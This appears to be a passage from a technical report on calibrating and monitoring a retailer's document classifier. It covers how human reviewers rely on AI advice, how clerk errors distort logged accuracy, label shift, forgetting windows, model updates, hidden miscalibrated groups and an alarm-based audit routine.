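Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared a stated probability with a written explanation. In one experiment, 100 students each picked the missing panel in ten visual puzzles. In another, 80 students each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In both experiments, each condition had 20 people, and the AI was right on six items and wrong on four. Agreement is the share of right AI answers that people adopted, and recovery is the share of wrong ones that people rejected in favour of the correct answer.

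| Task and what people saw besides the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

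On the puzzles, people corrected 30 of 80 AI errors with probabilities and 13 of 80 with explanations. This is not enough to conclude that probabilities protect people better against AI errors. The test across all four kinds of AI support gave p = .055, just short of the usual standard for significance. More seriously, the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised network, and each condition used puzzles chosen to fit its model's record, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

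On the LSAT the order was reversed, and explanations were clearly best. One likely reason is that the language model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, as the retailer's classifier does, while the network often spread its probability over several answers, which gives people a reason to doubt it. Nobody had calibrated either set of probabilities, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to corrected ones.

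Cohen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy on the puzzles would have been if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever its probability exceeded the runner-up's by more than 10 points, and had otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same people saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The calculation uses the answers of 20 people, but it suggests that confidence may be more useful for choosing what a person reads than as information for that person to weigh.

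The retailer's documents are text, like the LSAT questions, so an explanation that points to the decisive passage might help the clerk. But when Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer and then an explanation, the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). In an exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), much of the extra reliance that explanations produced was on wrong predictions.

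To find out which display works, the retailer has to compare the clerk's verdicts under each display, because the clerk's own opinion isn't enough to settle it. People in the 272-person study made better decisions but didn't report understanding the system better. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, the warnings didn't change how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

### How the clerk's mistakes enter the history

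The log treats the clerk's verdict as the truth. Let $a$ be a label's true accuracy, $m$ the share of wrong predictions that the clerk approves, and $f$ the share of right ones that the clerk overturns. The log then shows

$$a_{\text{recorded}} = a(1-f) + (1-a)\,m$$

Suppose 60% of chargeback predictions are right. If the clerk approves one wrong prediction in six and never overturns a right one, the logged accuracy is 0.67, which does little harm. If the clerk approves half of the wrong ones, the logged accuracy is 0.80. With 40 checks and the usual 20 imaginary ones, the estimate becomes 0.83. For a fee invoice with a raw confidence of 0.97, this raises the equal-weight blend to 0.902, so the retailer now accepts the invoice unread.

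In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected under every kind of support in the table. Those questions were hard, and a clerk reading a bill should do far better. The worry is that each wrong approval raises the number on the screen, and a higher number makes the next wrong approval more likely.

A reviewer's distrust can also keep a label's recorded accuracy below its true accuracy. Suppose the processor changes its template and the accuracy of "chargeback" returns to 0.95. If a clerk has learned to distrust the label and overturns one in ten correct predictions, the recorded accuracy will stay at about 0.86.

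Sinha and Pandey, whose learned score for routing bookkeepers' work came up in the previous section, also examined the bookkeepers themselves. Over six months, 483 reviewers made 541,621 checks and confirmed the model's prediction unchanged in 71% of them. A correction "survived" if no other reviewer later overturned it. Sinha and Pandey scored each pairing of a bookkeeper and a client business on speed, consistency and how rarely the bookkeeper revised earlier decisions, to see whether such behaviour reveals expertise. Among the pairings with few revisions they found two very different groups:

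| Group | Pairings | Behaviour score | Corrections that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of 85% or more | 1,211 | 70.1 | 99.2% |
| Survival below 85% | 577 | 76.2 | 5.2% |

The group whose corrections nearly all failed had the higher behaviour score. A clerk who works quickly and never reconsiders may be excellent or hardly reading, and the retailer can't tell which without checking the verdicts.

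Sinha and Pandey defined the groups by survival, so there had to be a gap, though not necessarily one as wide as 99.2% to 5.2%. They report that survival over all corrections stayed between 98.5% and 99.4%, however long the reviewer had worked with the client. The weak group's 5.2% fits with this only if that group made very few corrections, probably less than 2% of the total. Its bookkeepers may have done more harm by confirming wrong predictions, which survival doesn't measure. Sinha and Pandey conclude that reviewing well is a stable trait and not something people learn on the job, but survival was already 98.6% in the first week, which left hardly any room to improve.

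Survival is also a lenient test of whether a correction is right, because a correction survives if nobody looks at it again. Sinha and Pandey acknowledge that a wrong correction can also survive when reviewers share the same mistaken belief.

Their system also trains on the corrections, so a reviewer's mistakes can reach the model. It learns from the majority verdict on each recurring kind of transaction, which reduces the effect of any one person's errors, but this doesn't help a retailer with only one clerk.

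### What to show, and when

The blended number is fine for choosing which documents to review, but a clerk who saw it on screen would mistake it for a probability, and it wouldn't show why the document needs review. It would be better to show a clerk reviewing a chargeback how accurate that label has been and which label it is usually confused with. If the document is a doubtful invoice, the clerk would be better served by seeing that the classifier was unsure.

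No experiment seems to have compared showing confidence and past accuracy side by side with showing a single blend of the two, so this advice rests on results for each number separately. Those results also suggest leaving the raw confidence off the screen for a label like "chargeback", where it is high whether the prediction is right or wrong.

The retailer could go further and hide the classifier's answer until the clerk has chosen a label. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining people with an AI on ten datasets, with tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. Usually, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In the alternative, the person answers without seeing it, and if the two answers match, that answer stands. If they differ, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The alternative was more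 accurate on all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points overall, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

The advantage depends on the AI usually being right, as it was in 77% of these cases. When the AI was right, the alternative was 10.4 points more accurate than showing its advice, and when the AI was wrong, it was 11.9 points less accurate. Unaided people often made the same mistakes as the AI, and when a person and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, nobody looked further. Based on these averages, the two arrangements would be equally accurate if the AI were right about 53% of the time. June's chargeback predictions were right 65% of the time, so the alternative would still be slightly more accurate overall, but it could be less accurate on the fee invoices alone.

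For the log, the more important comparison is between people who saw the AI's answer and people who did not. Seeing it made people about 5.5 points more accurate when the AI was right and 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. The decisions were essentially yes-or-no, so in both cases people agreed with the AI about 5 points more often. If the clerk is as easily swayed, showing the classifier's label during the random audit would make every label's recorded accuracy about 5 points too high, so the audit should hide it. In ordinary review, the clerk can choose a label first and can revise it after seeing the classifier's label and that label's record. If the log keeps both choices, the retailer can measure how much the display changes the clerk's choices, and in which direction.

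A second person can check the clerk's work if the sample includes documents on which the clerk and the classifier agreed. Tie-breaks and checks of corrections alone don't cover those documents. In June, 70 of the 200 chargeback predictions were wrong. If the clerk approved one in six of these, about 12 of the 142 approvals would be errors, and the accuracy calculated from the log would be 0.71. A colleague who labels 30 of the approved documents without seeing the earlier answers would find two or three errors, which would correct the estimate to about 0.65. If the clerk had approved half of the wrong predictions, the colleague would find about six errors.

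## When a label's past accuracy misleads

Even if every verdict in the log is right, a label's accuracy last month can be a poor estimate of its accuracy next month. A label's accuracy can change without the classifier getting better or worse.

### When a label becomes rarer

Suppose that 90% of the documents that deserve a label get it (the recall, $r$), and so do 2% of the documents that don't deserve it (the false-positive rate, $f$). If a share $\pi$ of all documents deserve the label, Bayes' rule gives its accuracy:

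$$a = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a label to 90% of the documents that deserve it and 2% of those that don't. If 100 of 1,000 documents deserve the label, 90 of them get it, along with 18 of the other 900, so the label's accuracy is 90/108, or 0.83. If only 20 deserve it, 18 of them get it, along with about 20 of the other 980, and the accuracy is 0.48. The classifier treats each kind of document the same way in both cases, but in the second it assigns the label correctly to fewer documents and wrongly to about as many.

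If the label's recorded accuracy is still 0.83, the blended confidence is too high. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a raw confidence of 0.97 becomes 0.902, so the retailer accepts the label without checking it. With the label's current accuracy, the blended confidence would be 0.725.

Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on how common a label is, so they show whether a change in label frequencies caused the change in the label's accuracy. Prati and de Faria (2026) built an alarm on these two rates in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. It raised no excess false alarms when only the label frequencies changed, whereas alarms based on the overall error rate did. For the retailer, the false-positive rate of "chargeback" rose from 0.25% in March (10 of 4,000 other documents) to 1.2% in April (48 of 4,040). So the problem in April was a new kind of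 document, and correcting for frequencies alone would not have solved it.

### Correcting for new frequencies without new verdicts

If only the frequencies have changed, the retailer can work out the new accuracy without checking a single document. The share of documents that get the label is $s = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$, and the log shows $s$ directly. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{s - f}{r - f}$$

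In the example $s$ has fallen to 3.76%, so $\pi$ is 0.0176/0.88, or 2%, and Bayes' rule then gives the accuracy of 0.48.

Zhang and colleagues describe the general version of this method, which uses a table of how often the classifier confuses each pair of labels. A rival method guesses the new label frequencies, adjusts every document's probabilities for that guess, and takes the average of the adjusted probabilities as the next guess, repeating until the guesses stop changing much. It has usually been more accurate, but it needs probabilities calibrated for every label. Zhang and colleagues' own method starts by counting the labels of the most confident predictions and assumes that nearly all of these are right, which is a very poor starting point for the retailer's chargebacks.

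The new frequencies also give a correction for each document. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, write it as

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{w(y)\,p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_k w(k)\,p_{\text{old}}(k \mid x)}, \qquad w(y) = \frac{\text{new frequency of } y}{\text{old frequency of } y}$$

Here the weights are 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 for the label and 0.98/0.90 = 1.09 for everything else. Reweighting lowers a confidence of 0.97 to 0.86, and one of 0.90 to 0.62. It can also enlarge errors in the old probabilities. Podkopaev and Ramdas's bound multiplies those errors by twice the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, a factor of about 11 here, and adds a term for errors in the weights.

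*LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) uses the same weights to choose a temperature. For each candidate temperature, it reweights the old verdicts to match the new frequencies, estimates from them how often each label would be right at each confidence level, and compares this with the confidences on the new documents. It keeps the temperature with the smallest estimated error. On product reviews sorted into five star ratings, this cut the calibration error, summed over the ratings, from 19.2 to 3.4 (in the paper's units) on average over four text models. A temperature fitted to the old verdicts left an error of 6.1, and the best rival designed for label shift left 3.1. On photographs in 100 classes, LaSCal left an error of 5.9, while every rival left 25 or more. LaSCal needs a lot of data, however. Based on a test with only two classes, Popordanoska and colleagues suggest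 about 4,000 samples for a reliable estimate of the error.

All these methods assume that the documents within each true label look the same as before, and that no new true label has appeared. The April data break the first assumption, because the fee invoices are a new kind of invoice. The classifier made 200 chargeback predictions out of 4,200 in both March and April, so the formula for $\pi$ would have shown no change, and the estimated accuracy would have stayed at 95% when the real figure was 76%. If the 40 fee invoices had come on top of the usual chargebacks, the formula would have attributed the extra predictions to an increase in chargebacks and raised the estimate to 96%, while the real accuracy fell to 79%.

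### How fast to forget

The retailer needs fresh verdicts for a change like April's, but they help only if the old ones stop counting. A rolling window keeps the last $W$ checks of a label and weights them equally. Exponential forgetting keeps every check but lets it fade. Each new verdict $y_t$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) updates the estimate by

$$\hat a_t = \alpha\,\hat a_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,y_t$$

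with $\alpha$ a little below 1. As Prati and de Faria show, the result is as precise as a plain average of $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ checks. This allows a fair comparison between the two kinds of memory:

| Memory | Worth how many checks | Standard error at 0.70 accuracy | Share of a sudden change reflected after 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 20 | 20 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Forgetting, α = 0.905 | 20 | 0.10 | 86% |
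| Window of 40 | 40 | 0.07 | 50% |
| Forgetting, α = 0.951 | 40 | 0.07 | 63% |
| Window of 200 | 200 | 0.03 | 10% |
| Forgetting, α = 0.990 | 200 | 0.03 | 18% |

The retailer audits 40 chargeback predictions a month, so 20 checks take about two weeks. A memory equivalent to 200 checks gives a precise estimate, but in mid-April it would still have shown an accuracy close to March's. Exponential forgetting reacts faster at first than a window of equal precision, but the window contains no old data once $W$ checks have been made after the change. The length of the memory matters much more than the choice between the two methods, and length also seemed to be what mattered in Armstrong's test of MARGIN.

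These figures treat the checks as independent, but real errors often come in runs. On a stream of electricity-market data, Prati and de Faria found that the variance of the estimated error rate was about nine times what the formula predicts, so 99 effective checks were worth about 11. Part of the excess may be real drift, which they did not separate from the effect of runs. On airline data, there was almost no such loss. The retailer's errors also come in runs, because one company sends most of the documents that cause them.

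No fixed length suits every change. Long windows can miss rapid drift and short ones can miss gradual drift, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes in its review of the detectors. ADWIN, an algorithm that Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, adjusts the length automatically. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes how it works:

1. Add each new observation to the window.
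2. Try every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part.
3. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a set margin, discard the older part.

The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks soon after a change. With 40 checks a month, it can quickly detect only large changes.

The retailer may learn that a document was mislabelled only when a bill falls overdue, weeks after accepting it. If right answers are confirmed sooner than wrong ones, the most recent weeks will always look more accurate than they were. Prati and de Faria count each pending item using the model's calibrated probabilities until its correct label is known. In their tests, this recovered recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision. The blend uses precision, so it's safer to have the clerk confirm the labels of the audited documents the same day.

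### When the classifier itself is replaced

The retailer needs a new count for a new version of the classifier, but it can reuse the old verdict on any document that both versions label the same way, because the verdict depends only on the document and its label.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes an audit of model updates based on where two versions disagree. If they disagree on a share $\rho$ of the items, their overall accuracies can't differ by more than $\rho$. When $\rho$ is small enough, nobody has to check anything. Otherwise, people check only a sample of the disagreements. In Balachandran's tests, the updates that needed checking took a median of 327 verdicts, compared with 2,906 for checking items at random.

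Even when two versions of a classifier rarely disagree, the accuracy of a single label can change a lot. Suppose the old version makes 200 chargeback predictions, 140 of them right. The new version agrees on 140 of the 200 documents, labels the other 60 as invoices, and changes nothing else. The versions disagree on only 1.4% of all 4,200 documents, so overall accuracy has changed by at most 1.4 points. But if the old version was wrong on all 60 documents, the accuracy of "chargeback" is now 100%, and if all 60 were genuine chargebacks, it is 80/140, or 57%. The clerk can find the label's new accuracy by reading those 60 documents.

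The verdicts in the log include the correct label, so the retailer can also run the new version on the documents it has already audited and recompute each label's accuracy. It has to weight these documents, because their chance of being audited depended on their old label. A document that has moved from "invoice" to "chargeback" had a one-in-ten chance, so it counts as ten documents, while one that was already "chargeback" had a one-in-five chance and counts as five. The retailer also has to leave out any document used to train the new version, because the classifier may have memorised the answer.

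After an update, the retailer has to recompute the average confidence and the raw weight even for labels whose accuracy carries over, because two versions of the classifier can agree on a label but give it different confidences, such as 0.80 and 0.99. Balachandran's main guarantee excludes measures of calibration for this reason.

A full reset is right when a label's meaning changes, as in France's new occupational classification, because the old verdicts follow the old definition. If only one supplier's template has changed, dropping that supplier's records is enough. When the old record is only doubtful, the label's past accuracy can replace the overall accuracy as the starting guess, with a low $\kappa$ so that new checks soon outweigh it.

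### A bad group inside a good label

Suppose 100 of the 4,000 documents labelled "invoice" arrive in a new format. The classifier gets 80 of these wrong, and 40 of the other 3,900. That makes 120 errors in 4,000, so label accuracy is still 97%. A new-format document with a raw confidence of 0.97 gets a blended confidence of 0.97, and the retailer accepts it. The label history doesn't correct this overconfidence because it averages a group that is right 20% of the time with one that is right 99% of the time.

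Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for such groups without being told what they are. For every checked answer they take the residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence. A right answer at 0.97 has a residual of 0.03, and a wrong one has a residual of −0.97. A small neural network $\phi$ gives each input a position in an abstract space, and the estimated miscalibration of an input $x$ is a weighted average of the residuals around it:

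$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}, \qquad K(x, x_i) = e^{-\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

The weight $K$ is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant ones, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Training moves the inputs to maximize the squares of these averages. Positive and negative residuals cancel when mixed, so the network learns to put overconfident and underconfident answers in different regions.

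The network could make the averages large by putting each input in its own neighbourhood, since each average would then be a single residual. Such averages would reflect only chance, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar penalise any neighbourhood whose total weight falls below a minimum.

In tests of 12 language models on four sets of questions, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error in 18 of the 48 combinations. On average, that region held 41% of the test items. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved overall calibration but often worsened it in regions where it had been good. Correcting the confidence in each answer with its local estimate reduced the error in the overconfident and underconfident regions without worsening calibration elsewhere.

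The retailer's new format is a much smaller target, at 2.5% of invoices rather than 41% of test items. An audit of 400 invoices would include about ten documents in that format, and a minimum neighbourhood size large enough to suppress noise might well average them with documents in other formats. The method worked very well in artificial tests, but those used 10,000 items.

With so few verdicts, it's better to start by looking at the mistakes. The audit should find about 12 wrong invoices, and about eight of them would share the new format. A clerk who compared them side by side would almost certainly notice this. If two of the ten audited documents in this format are right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy is 0.06 to 0.51. Smoothing with $\kappa = 20$ towards the label's accuracy of 0.97 gives 0.71, so the blend would send every document in this format to the clerk. At the costs used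 earlier, having the clerk read those 100 documents saves 1,400 a month.

Finer groups also produce false alarms. If the 4,000 invoices are divided among 40 suppliers, each supplier gets about ten checks. Even if every supplier's invoices are labelled with 97% accuracy, each supplier has a 3.4% chance of showing two or more errors, so one or two of the 40 will do so in a typical month. The chance of three or more errors is only 0.3% per supplier, or about one month in nine across all 40. Three errors are therefore a sensible trigger. This trigger will almost always catch a group as bad as the new format, but it will catch a group with 80% accuracy in only about one month in three.

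### Rare, new and missing labels

Smoothing gives a label with no history the overall accuracy as its estimate. Suppose the retailer adds the label "dispute fee" to its classifier. The label's estimate starts at 0.90, so a first prediction with a raw confidence of 0.97 has a blended confidence of 0.935, and the retailer would accept it although nobody has checked the label. If the label's true accuracy is 0.60, the estimate typically needs more than ten checks to fall below 0.80, where the blend sends all of the label's predictions to review.

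The remedy is to have a person check every prediction of a new label at first. After 29 correct predictions in a row, or 45 out of 46, the retailer can be 95% confident that the label's accuracy is above 0.90. If a label appears only five times a month, it makes sense to keep checking every prediction, since this takes little work and a 20% audit would check only one a month.

Short windows make rare labels harder to follow. If a label accounts for a share $p$ of the checks, the last $W$ checks include none for that label with probability $(1-p)^W$. For a label with 1% of the checks and a window of 100, that probability is 37%. Rare events also tend to come in bursts, so a label can be missing more often than the formula predicts. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria, two labels that each made up about 8% of the data were missing from 58% of the windows of 60, while the formula predicts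 less than 1%. Some software reports an accuracy of 0 or 1 for a missing label, when it should report no value. The retailer avoids most of the problem by giving each label its own window.

If the true label isn't among the classifier's labels, every answer is wrong. For example, the payment processor might start sending annual tax statements, which the classifier would have to call invoices, chargebacks or credit notes. If it gives enough of them the same label, that label's recorded accuracy falls, and the blend sends predictions of that label to the clerk. The blend can do no more than this, because it changes only the confidence, not the answer. The clerk's screen has to offer "none of these" as a verdict. Otherwise the clerk will choose the nearest available label, and the log will record an error as a correct answer.

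Some part of the system has to learn the missing answer from the clerk. Grassi (2026), in *OCRR*, tested this with questions from bank customers, which fall into 77 types. Each system could initially recognize 67 types and then received a stream of questions of the other ten, with a correction after every wrong answer. Frozen classifiers, which can't learn from corrections, scored 0% on the new types and about 95% on the familiar ones. Grassi's system stores every corrected question and labels a new question by a vote among the most similar stored ones. It passed 70% on the new types after about 100 corrections and ended at 89%, with 95% on the familiar types.

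Accuracy depended heavily on which questions the memory kept. When it held only the latest 500, accuracy reached 98% on the new types but fell to 6% on the familiar ones, because newer questions had replaced them. With a random sample of 500 from everything seen so far, accuracy was 73% on the new types and 84% on the familiar ones. If all of the retailer's labels shared one rolling window, a burst of checks on one label would similarly push out earlier checks on the others.

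### What unlabelled data cannot show

The retailer provably cannot correct its confidences from the new documents alone unless it assumes something about how the data have changed.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* gives a short proof. Suppose all the new documents look alike and get the same confidence. In one possible world 25% of the labels are right, and in another 75% are. The old verdicts and the new documents are identical in both worlds, so a method that uses nothing else must return the same number in both. That number is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

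*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for systems that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. For each label, the set must include that label in at least, say, 90% of the cases where it is the true one. A system can always meet this requirement by returning every label, so the result concerns whether it can do so with sets small enough to be useful.

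The proof again compares two worlds with the same documents. For the retailer, the processor's new documents might be invoices in one world and chargebacks in the other. A system with no new verdicts must treat them identically in both. To be reliable in the world where they are chargebacks, it has to include "chargeback" in their sets often enough, which only makes the sets larger in the world where they are invoices. More unlabelled documents don't help, because they only show more precisely what the new documents look like. The proof doesn't rule out methods such as LaSCal, which assume that the change is a label shift, because under that assumption one of the two worlds is impossible.

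New verdicts solve the problem, but the number needed per label grows with $\log K/\varepsilon^2$, where $K$ is the number of labels and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in each label's cutoff. Halving this error therefore requires four times as many verdicts. For 60 labels, 90% reliability and 95% confidence that the guarantee holds for all labels at once, producing any set smaller than the full list requires at least 74 verdicts per label.

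Only tests can show how often label-free corrections go wrong in practice. Han and colleagues fitted cutoffs on old data and applied them to new data. When a classifier of everyday objects moved from clip art to photographs, a shared cutoff kept the true label in the predicted set 98% of the time overall, but only 19% of the time for the worst label. Fitting a separate cutoff for each label on the old data raised the worst label to 86%. But when a system for recognising human actions moved to a different dataset and sensor, separate cutoffs made almost no difference, and the worst label was covered about 0% of the time either way. The old cutoffs did not show in advance whether fitting them separately would help.

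*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tested corrections to a single confidence, as in the retailer's case. Eight small open language models judged whether answers were right in eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to summaries. The paper fitted each correction on one task and applied it to another, in 448 combinations. Without a correction, the average Brier score was 0.414.

| Correction | Verdicts from the new task | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases made worse |
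|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from one other task | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature from all other tasks | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling from one other task | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same, adjusted for label shift | 0 | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature from the new task | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |

So corrections without new verdicts often helped. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that no such method can be guaranteed to work. These models were probably so overconfident on every task that a temperature from almost any other task improved their confidences. On four newer and larger models, whose raw confidences were better, Platt scaling from another task made confidences worse in 55% of cases, while Platt scaling with 16 new verdicts still helped on average.

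The label-shift adjustment improved the Brier score in a simulation where the change was a label shift. It failed on the real tasks because its assumption was false there, and nothing in the unlabelled data showed this. The comparisons are noisy, with only 24 test items per task, but the temperature correction with 16 new verdicts also beat Platt scaling fitted on another task when a different model wrote the answers.

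A drop in accuracy between tasks was a poor guide to whether a correction would carry over. Its correlation with the harm from Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that included zero. A formal test for bad corrections can only reject, so it never wrongly approved one, but it detected just 13% of the failures even with 1,024 verdicts per task. Sixteen verdicts are better used to fit a new temperature than to run this test.

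### A monitoring routine

For the retailer, a workable routine has five parts:

1. Every week, draw about 10 chargeback predictions and 100 invoice predictions at random, plus every prediction of a rare or new label. The clerk labels them without seeing the classifier's answer and can choose "none of these".
2. Every week, look at each label's share of the predictions, its average confidence and any new senders or formats. These figures need no verdicts, and a jump in one of them is a reason to check more documents.
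3. After every verdict, update a running alarm for that label.
4. Every month, recompute the label accuracies with a memory worth about 40 checks for "chargeback" and more for "invoice", and sort the wrong answers by sender and format.
5. After every update of the classifier, rerun the audited documents and check the disagreements between versions.

For the alarm, the retailer can adapt the control chart in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025). The chart compares two explanations of the verdicts, one in which the forecasts are calibrated and one in which they are off by an amount the user specifies. Suppose "chargeback" should have an accuracy of 0.95, and the retailer wants to detect a drop to 0.76 quickly. Each right answer adds $\log(0.76/0.95) = -0.22$ to a running total, and each wrong one adds $\log(0.24/0.05) = 1.57$. The total resets to zero if it becomes negative,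 and the alarm sounds if it passes a limit.

So seven right answers cancel one error. With a limit of 5, false alarms come on average at most once in about 150 checks, or nearly four months. In April the alarm would typically have sounded after 25 to 30 checks, or about three weeks. It would hardly react to a drop to 0.90, because the total then tends to drift back to zero. The retailer should therefore specify the smallest drop it would want to act on.

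Any statistic accumulated since deployment eventually responds too slowly to changes in the data. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a test for medical risk models that needs only a few running sums per group of patients. If the sums are never restarted, the test shows whether the model has been calibrated on average since deployment. To track drift, the hospital restarts them each month or quarter and tests each period separately.

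| What the retailer finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A label's share of predictions changes, but its recall and false-positive rate hold steady | Recompute its accuracy with Bayes' rule and confirm it in the next audit |
| The alarm for a label sounds | Send all its predictions to the clerk and drop verdicts from before the change |
| Three errors from one sender or format in a month's audit | Send that group to the clerk |
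| Several verdicts of "none of these" | Send similar documents to the clerk, and add a label when the classifier is next retrained |
| The versions disagree about many of a label's predictions | Review that label until it has new checks |

The retailer should suspend automatic acceptance for a single label when its alarm sounds, when its meaning changes, or when it has gone a month without a random audit. It should suspend acceptance for all labels if several alarms sound together, if a new version goes live before anyone has compared it with the old one, or if a second check shows that the clerk has been approving wrong labels.

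During a suspension the clerk reads every prediction, so at 200 chargeback predictions a month, 46 checks take about a week. But the processor bills once a month, and the classifier could easily be right 46 times in a row in a week without an invoice from the processor. The retailer should wait until the next bill has arrived and the classifier has labelled it correctly.
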